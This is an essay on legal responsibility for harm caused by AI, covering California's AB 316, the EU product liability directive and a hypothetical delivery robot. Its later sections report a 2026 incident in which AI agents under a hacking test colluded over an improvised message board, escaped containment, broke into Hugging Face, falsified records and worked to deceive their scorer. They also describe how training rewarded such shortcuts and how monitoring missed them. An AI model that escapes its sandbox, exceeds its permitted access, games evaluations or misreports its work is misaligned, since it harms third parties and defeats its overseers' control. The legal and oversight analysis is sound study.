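The ban targets an old exception in the law of causation. Careless people are normally liable for the harm that follows, but they may not be if an independent event intervenes. A garage that forgets to tighten a wheel is liable if the wheel comes off, but probably not if the driver notices the wobble, pulls over safely, and a falling tree then hits the car.

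CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) includes a hypothetical example from the legislature's analysts, in which a company sells navigation software for driverless cars without properly testing it near construction zones. The software misreads a road closure and accelerates into a pedestrian. Before AB 316, the company might have compared the software's decision to the falling tree, but the law now prevents it from doing so.

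The analysts knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. As an example of an attempt, they cited Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. One of the bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, replied that courts can take decades to act and had needed 25 years to apply ordinary product liability to Amazon's marketplace.

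### What a defendant can still argue

The bill originally contained little more than the ban. TechNet, which represents technology executives, said the bill would create strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the Senate added a clause that preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Baker Botts concludes that AB 316 does not create strict liability, which seems right.

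A company therefore cannot say "the robot decided to do it", but it can say "no reasonable company would have expected a robot to do that". It could support either statement with the same records and expert witnesses. The analysis in CalMatters suggests that the bill would also stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the amended text allows evidence on foreseeability. Courts will have to separate the two defences, and the wording of the statute favours the defendant. Foreseeability is also an issue in California's suit against OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents.

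The ban closes little of the responsibility gap. A defendant can still argue, much as Matthias did, that nobody had enough control to be responsible. AB 316 makes the most difference to careless companies, which Königs, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would blame anyway. A careful company that could not have expected the harm still has a good defence to a negligence claim, which leaves the injured person to bear the loss.

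### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. Both make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May because products launched that day would have come under neither directive. The old one covers only products from before 9 December.

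Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or on its own, unless it is free and open-source and was developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess this, they must consider the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

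Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They cannot do so if the defect comes from software they still control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. As long as the maker of a learning machine can update its software, it cannot use the excuse of Matthias's rover programmer, that the machine changed after release. Control under the directive therefore depends on the ability to intervene rather than the ability to predict, which was Matthias's criterion.

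Injured people must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a neural network. The directive helps them in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that people can easily understand. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
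- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, it is enough to show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is *likely*.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. They address what Veluwenkamp calls an epistemic responsibility gap, though only for the question of who pays.

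The directive also keeps a defence for *development risks*. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Proving this is much harder than proving that a reasonable company would not have expected the harm. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the equivalent defence in the old directive depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what is usual in the industry.

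The directive is less clear about when the defect must have been undiscoverable if the product remains under the manufacturer's control. It refers to the time of sale "or" the period of control, so a manufacturer could argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at the time of sale. On that reading, a company that released a chatbot just before researchers discovered emergent misalignment could rely on the defence for years afterwards. It seems more sensible to require the manufacturer to keep up with the science for as long as it can send updates.

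The directive covers only death, injury (including recognised psychological injury), and damage to private property or data. Matthias's executive, who lost money by missing a meeting, would get no compensation under it, and neither would Air Canada's passenger or anyone Tay insulted.

### Late laws and a withdrawn one

A directive requires governments to change their laws, and an injured person cannot normally rely on it directly against a company. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to make the changes, and many will miss that deadline. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries, including Belgium, had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

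Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the directive's deadline. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

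The national laws will also differ. Countries may drop the development-risk defence under certain conditions, and Finland will continue its long-standing exclusion of it. Finland and Sweden have also removed the word "excessive" from their drafts, so claimants there would only need to face difficulties, rather than excessive difficulties, in proving their case. Lanphear and colleagues doubt whether the directive allows this, and expect claimants to look for the most favourable country.

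In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for lawsuits based on *fault*. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*).

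The withdrawal matters most for harm that the product directive does not cover, such as when an AI system wrongly refuses someone a job or a loan. But the proposal would not have closed Matthias's gap, because a company that was not at fault would still not have been liable.

Some politicians want to bring it back. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, but Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

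That may be true of prevention, but the AI Act imposes safety duties and fines and does not compensate victims. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. The product directive covers those stages poorly, because a manufacturer is exempt if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service.

### A delivery robot in a cycle lane

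A company sells delivery robots that learn from each trip, and rewards them for speed. After three months one robot has learned to save time by cutting diagonally across a cycle lane instead of using the marked crossing. A cyclist hits it and breaks her collarbone. (The case and its figures are invented.)

Suppose first that the company gave its robots no rule about cycle lanes. Under ordinary negligence law, the cyclist must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. A collision with a cyclist is an obvious risk for a machine rewarded for hurrying through a city, even though nobody could have predicted this particular shortcut. Her difficulty is finding out how the company trained the robot. In California, section 1714.46 also helps her by preventing the company from claiming that the robot's choice of route was an independent cause.

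Under the EU directive she would not have to show that the company was careless. She could argue that cyclists are entitled to expect robots not to cut across their lane. If the robot counts as machinery and went on sale after the Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, she could also cite the regulation's rule against learned changes that create a hazard. A breach of that rule would lead the court to presume a defect.

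She would probably win under all three sets of rules. Suppose instead that the company was careful. It programmed the robots to stay out of cycle lanes except at crossings, and they passed thorough tests. The robots recognise a lane by its painted lines. One robot learns to adjust its camera for low sun, and at one of the new settings the lines no longer show up in the image. Nobody had reported such a problem, and the court accepts that a reasonable company would not have tested for it.

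The cyclist now loses her negligence claim, because the company took reasonable care. Section 1714.46 doesn't help her, since the company has no need to blame the robot. Under the directive, the company will probably have to pay. The robot was unsafe, and the company could still update its software. The development-risk defence is unlikely to succeed, because anyone who had tested the robot at that camera setting could have discovered the defect, even if no reasonable company would have run that test.

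| | Ordinary negligence | Negligence in California since 2026 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cyclist must show | Carelessness that caused her injury | The same | A defect that caused her injury, with the help of presumptions |
| "The robot did it by itself" | Untested, and unlikely to work | Barred | No defence while the company controls the software |
| "We took every reasonable precaution" | A good defence | A good defence | No defence |
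| "Nobody could have discovered the defect" | A good defence | A good defence | A defence in most countries, if the company proves it |

California also has strict liability for defective products, which its Supreme Court introduced in 1963. A strict liability claim would bring the cyclist closer to the European position, since a robot is plainly a product. American courts are still deciding when the rule applies to software on its own.

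The company's best reply in Europe may be that the robot was not defective. It could show that its robots injure far fewer cyclists than couriers on mopeds do, and argue that nobody is entitled to expect them to be safer. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a court must still decide how safe the robot had to be, and the directive does not settle whether to judge that by the whole fleet's record or by this robot's behaviour in the cycle lane.

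The rules also differ when another person shares the blame. Suppose the company was careless, but a badly parked van hid the robot from the cyclist. She loses 30,000 in wages and medical bills, and the court values her pain at 20,000. It assigns 70% of the fault to the company and 30% to the van's driver. In a California negligence case, she can recover all of the 30,000 from the company, but only the company's share of the 20,000:

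30,000 + 0.7 × 20,000 = 44,000

Under the directive, the driver's fault does not reduce what the company owes her. If national law allows compensation for pain, she can recover the full 50,000 from the company, which can then try to recover part of it from the driver. This spares her some of the trouble that arises when several parties share responsibility, though it does not settle who was to blame.

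### Paying without being to blame

Critics can object that compensation is not the same as moral responsibility. The careful company's insurer might pay the cyclist 50,000 without anyone admitting wrongdoing, and perhaps nobody did anything wrong. A careless company might pay the same amount and learn nothing. Payment therefore doesn't show that a company was culpable, and it can prevent people from finding out whether it was, as Uber's settlement did after the Tempe crash.

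The objection is correct, but it matters less to someone who has a hospital bill to pay. Strict liability gives the cyclist money but may not give her an explanation, the reverse of Kiener's answerability. The directive's disclosure rules could give her some of both, but only if she goes to court and does not settle first.

Defenders of strict liability reply that it gives manufacturers a reason to prevent harm, which is the duty that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. The analysts quoted by CalMatters make a similar argument for negligence law, saying that the prospect of liability motivates companies to invest in testing and monitoring. The argument is stronger for strict liability when a system is hard to predict. Suppose a careful company has 2,000 robots on the streets, which injure ten cyclists a year at an average cost of 50,000 each. An engineer discovers that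 an extra sensor would prevent half the injuries, at a cost of 100 per robot per year. The sensors would cost

2,000 × 100 = 200,000

and prevent injuries worth

5 × 50,000 = 250,000

Under strict liability, the company saves 50,000 a year by fitting the sensors. Under negligence law, it may pay for none of the injuries unless a cyclist's lawyer discovers that the sensors would have worked, so it could save 200,000 by leaving them out. The company knows far more about its robots than any lawyer does. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for such sensors.

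This incentive has a drawback. If moped couriers injure twice as many cyclists as robots do, but their employers pay only when someone was careless, strict liability could make the robots more expensive to run even though they are safer. The incentive is also weaker for a company that is fully insured at a fixed premium, or that would go bankrupt before it could pay for a very large disaster. And it works only for harm that the law compensates, so a manufacturer pays nothing if its robot frightens cyclists every day but never hits one.

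## OpenAI's agents and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The delivery robot was hypothetical, but California's courts already have a real case about machines that did something nobody planned. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

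The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each had to break into a practice program by a specified route and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure the most the agents could do. It relied instead on keeping them away from the internet and from each other.

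METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they expected the results to be useful to the group. They also tended to help their "peers".

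METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly took part. At most about 50 did not, and some of those may just have been busy cheating in another way.

The intruders copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords to Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said they also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

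### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task. They did not just submit it, because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. But as METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the text. An engineer who knew the scorer well would have had no reason to predict an elaborate attempt to evade a check that did not exist.

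Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later listed the mistaken assumptions she had held before the investigation. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or one agent with several helpers. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled, and that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tests so that others could learn from the result, or to put so much work into falsifying the records of what they had done. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, though all of them seemed to be small trials.

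This is good evidence of surprise, since Cotra studies such risks for a living and already knew about the break-in. But she was wrong about how the agents had organised themselves and about their goals. She does not say she had thought a break-in by AI agents unlikely.

OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, traces part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely. Other agents earned rewards for probing parts of the system they had no legitimate reason to access, or learned to exchange information through improvised channels. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, OpenAI had rewarded something slightly different from what it wanted. It found these cases only when it reviewed the training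 records after the attack.

The test then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and many of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Numbers mattered as well. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would start a message board if left to itself, and a company runs 20,000 of them. (The figures are invented.) The chance that at least one does so is

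1 − (1 − 0.0002)^20,000 ≈ 0.98

whereas a company that tried out 100 agents would have only a 2% chance of seeing it. Nor would the other agents stay at one in 5,000 once there was a board for them to find. Matthias's lifts had to learn from their own mistakes, but here an agent could pick up where hundreds of others had left off. The group's behaviour could therefore change from one day to the next without any change to the weights of the models.

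### What OpenAI knew, and when

The break-in may still have been foreseeable. OpenAI's report lists a series of earlier events, some of which its staff saw at the time.

| Date (2026) | Event | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent with an impossible task tries to get round the block on internet access, and fails | None reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other notes in a shared software store | None reported |
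| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | At about this time, an internal team notices a case of forbidden internet access and use of the message board |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the software store | None until the next day |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test and the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' activity, and staff find that agents had taken it over | OpenAI takes it offline and blocks the known weaknesses |
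| 7 July | Testing resumes | |
| 8–9 July | Agents find a new weakness and reach the internet | None reported |

On two occasions in May, agents used passwords belonging to Hugging Face's users. OpenAI reports finding this in its later investigation and does not say that anybody noticed at the time. If nobody did, the company was not looking hard enough, which is a different failing from ignoring a warning.

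The advice of 27 June is easier to defend than it looks, because a hacking test naturally sets off alarms designed to detect hackers. Learning that the suspicious activity came from ExploitGym may have reassured the investigators. But they had also found the message board, which was not part of the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

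The decision to resume on 7 July is much harder to defend. By then staff knew that agents taking this test had seized control of a system outside it. OpenAI had closed the weaknesses those agents had used, but the test was meant to see whether agents could find unknown ones, and they found another within two days. Nobody could have predicted the message board's internal politics or the choice of Hugging Face as a target, but a reasonable person who knew what OpenAI's responders knew on 7 July would have expected the agents to try to get out again, and would have realised that they could reach other people's computers if they got onto the internet.

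It is less clear whether any one person knew enough. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July, although an internal team had come across it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June. As at Uber, this problem of many hands existed inside the company before anybody was harmed. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the company cannot use their failure to tell each other as a defence, but it is harder to say which individual deserves blame.

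OpenAI could also have monitored the agents' written reasoning. It already did this for the agents that its staff used for coding, but had mostly not extended the monitoring to research tests. It says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company now knows what to look for. But the agents discussed their plans quite openly in their reasoning, so even a cruder monitor would have had a fair chance of detecting them.

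### "Do not behave predictably"

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI well knows that its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

These statements are compatible. A dog's owner, for example, can foresee that it may bite without being able to predict when. The complaint also treats the unpredictability as part of the reason that OpenAI was at fault. Matthias holds that being unable to predict a machine excuses its maker, whereas California holds that a maker who knows it cannot predict a machine has to keep it somewhere secure. The common law has long taken California's view of animals. People who keep a dog that they know to be vicious are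 liable for its bites, even if they were careful and never know what will set it off.

California's version seems the better one, but unpredictability alone is not enough to support it. Every large model is unpredictable, including one that only writes poems and needs no secure laboratory. The complaint also depends on the allegations that the models were able to carry out cyberattacks, that OpenAI removed their usual safeguards, and that the test environment was flawed and poorly supervised. The first two would be true of any serious test of a model's hacking ability. Similarly, a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus has to grow it, and nobody calls this negligent if the containment is good. The case therefore depends mostly on whether the test environment was flawed and poorly supervised.

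The complaint also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape. A court may have to decide which it did, since ignoring a warning is much worse than missing one.

OpenAI could object that this approach punishes candour. The complaint cites the company's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence of what it knew, and a less thoughtful developer would have left less evidence. This objection is weakened because negligence law considers what a reasonable company would have found out as well as what the company actually knew, so a developer gains little by not investigating the risks.

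The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights the whole community shares. It does not claim negligence. Much of the complaint is therefore about honesty. It alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight that did not exist, and that it stonewalled the state's investigation.

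The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the company and the foundation behind it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to

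80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which would hardly trouble OpenAI. Courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, and that would produce a far larger sum. Even so, the orders are probably the greater threat.

The figure of 80 is evidence that the Hugging Face break-in was not a freak event, but it is weaker evidence that the break-in was foreseeable in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since the break-in. Incidents that nobody had discovered by July could not have warned anyone, so a court would need to know how many of the 80 OpenAI knew about by then. It would also need to know what counts as losing control, which could mean anything from a forbidden download to an attack on a hospital.

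OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to cooperate with the attorney general. Bonta told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). OpenAI's published reply points to the rest of the industry rather than blaming the machines.

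### Can a company hack without knowing it?

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued first, on 29 September, asking the same San Francisco court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. The group also cites AB 316, the ban on blaming the AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

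AB 316 may help LASST less than it hopes. It removes one defence but does not establish that OpenAI had the knowledge the computer crime law requires. OpenAI can say, without blaming the agents, that it did not know about the break-in until a week after it had ended. Judging by Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST's answer is that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The events of 27 June and 5 July give that some support, but OpenAI could have known that its agents had misbehaved inside its own network without knowing that they were breaking into someone else's.

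OpenAI's admitted inability to predict its agents therefore works against it in a suit over whether it took enough care, because that inability was a reason to take more. It may help OpenAI in a suit over whether the company *knowingly* caused a particular intrusion, since it is a fairly good answer to that claim. Hacking laws require knowledge because until recently a break-in always had a person behind it who meant to do it.

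Both cases are at an early stage, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI was at fault. Hugging Face did not bring either case.

### Routine testing

OpenAI describes the work that led to the break-in as "routine testing". Together with the remark about every major laboratory, this amounts to the defence that OpenAI did what others in its position do.

Courts have mostly refused to treat custom as conclusive. In 1928 two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an American appeals court held the owners of these tugs liable in 1932. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, because it suggests what is practical and what experienced people consider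 worth the trouble. It cannot be the final test, because an industry could then make any careless practice acceptable by adopting it widely.

Professions get more deference. American courts have generally judged doctors by what other doctors do, on the grounds that lay jurors cannot second-guess a surgeon. In a 1974 exception, two eye specialists had not tested a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma. Hardly any specialist then tested patients under 40, but the Supreme Court of Washington State held the two negligent because the test was simple and harmless. Doctors also earn the deference by submitting to licensing and discipline. AI developers do not, so they have a weaker claim to set their own standard. Their customs also carry less weight than those thousands of doctors have refined over decades, because they are only a few years old and come from a handful of competing companies.

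Testing a model's hacking ability with the filters off is common, and a laboratory that released powerful models without doing so would deserve more criticism than one that tested them first. California can accept this, because its complaint is about containment and supervision. The fact that other laboratories run such tests does not answer the charge that OpenAI did not watch this one.

The claim that every laboratory has the same problem may even help the state. If the whole industry had identified the danger of agents disobeying their instructions, OpenAI almost certainly knew about it too. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Although such reports make OpenAI look less unusual, they also make the next incident easier to foresee, so a company that resumes this kind of test today without much stronger isolation could not claim any surprise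 if one occurred.

### What the ACM code asked for

Computing's code of ethics already covered most of this. The alert of 27 June clearly called for the reassessment that principle 2.5 requires. Before 7 July, somebody should have asked whether agents that had broken out once could do so again by another route, and the tests should not have gone ahead without a convincing answer.

The code also applies to the failure of communication inside OpenAI. Under principle 1.2, members must report any signs of risk that might lead to harm, and if their leaders do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle. Telling an on-call colleague would not have been enough if the people with authority still did not understand. Under principle 3.4, leaders should support processes that make this kind of conduct normal.

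The code sets no deadline, but OpenAI has now set one for itself. If its safety, security and research teams receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the presumption in June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. It is an excellent rule, and engineers in other dangerous industries would recognise it. However, OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and could drop it.

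### Shares that do not add up

Some theorists think the trouble lies deeper than any missing rule. An impossibility theorem from 2026 concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. It holds that once the agents are autonomous enough, no way of assigning responsibility can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. In plain words, conditions of this kind say that:

1. people are responsible only for what they helped to cause;
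2. nobody's share is larger than their ability to foresee the outcome;
3. somebody has a share that is more than trivial;
4. the shares add up to the whole.

A simplified case shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose all the people at a company could together foresee 60% of what led to a break-in, however one measures that, and machines cannot bear responsibility. The second condition then limits the people's shares of responsibility to a total of 0.6, while the fourth requires a total of 1. More auditing might raise the 0.6 a little, but it will stay below 1 as long as the agents keep surprising their makers.

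An argument of this sort can be valid and still leave the question open, because its conclusion depends on whether the conditions hold. The fourth condition assumes that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. Kiener rejects this assumption, and it contradicts the 2010 rules on computing artefacts. Simpson and Müller would also reject the fourth condition, but for the opposite reason, since they accept that some deaths leave blame that belongs to no one. If we drop the condition, the conflict disappears.

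"Foreseeing the outcome" in the second condition can mean two things. If it means predicting what the agents would do, OpenAI's staff could foresee very little, but this reading relies on Matthias's doubtful premise that control requires prediction. If it means expecting this kind of harm, they could foresee a great deal by 7 July, and the theorem applies much less well to the case. It may still be right about some future group of agents whose makers cannot foresee even the kind of harm the agents might cause.

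### Who investigates?

To apply any of these standards, someone has to find out what happened and why. In the United States, the NTSB does this for air and road accidents, and after the break-in people called for independent investigation of the root causes of AI incidents too. METR had already described in July what such an investigation should cover, including whether an incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training.

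METR's investigation was limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI, all about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the adequacy of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but the investigators say their report discloses any redaction that was important to their conclusions. There were more than a thousand records, many of them millions of words long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

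METR's outside view was still useful. OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but METR found that their main aim was to understand the scorer. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that motive.

METR depends on companies inviting it in, and it admits that this affected some of its judgements about editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A company might not invite it back after a harsh report. The state can issue subpoenas, but it wants the answers for a lawsuit, and it alleges that OpenAI sent little more than blog posts and redacted messages. Its complaint also quotes OpenAI's later admission that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and this may discourage other companies from publishing similar admissions.

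The NTSB avoids both difficulties because it can investigate without an invitation and its reports cannot be used as evidence in suits for damages. A similar body for AI would need a statute, staff who understand the models, and a way to protect trade secrets. Companies would no doubt object to the expense and the intrusion. But such a body could have asked questions that METR had no authority to ask: who gave the advice on 27 June, what they had been told about the events of May, and who approved the restart on 7 July.
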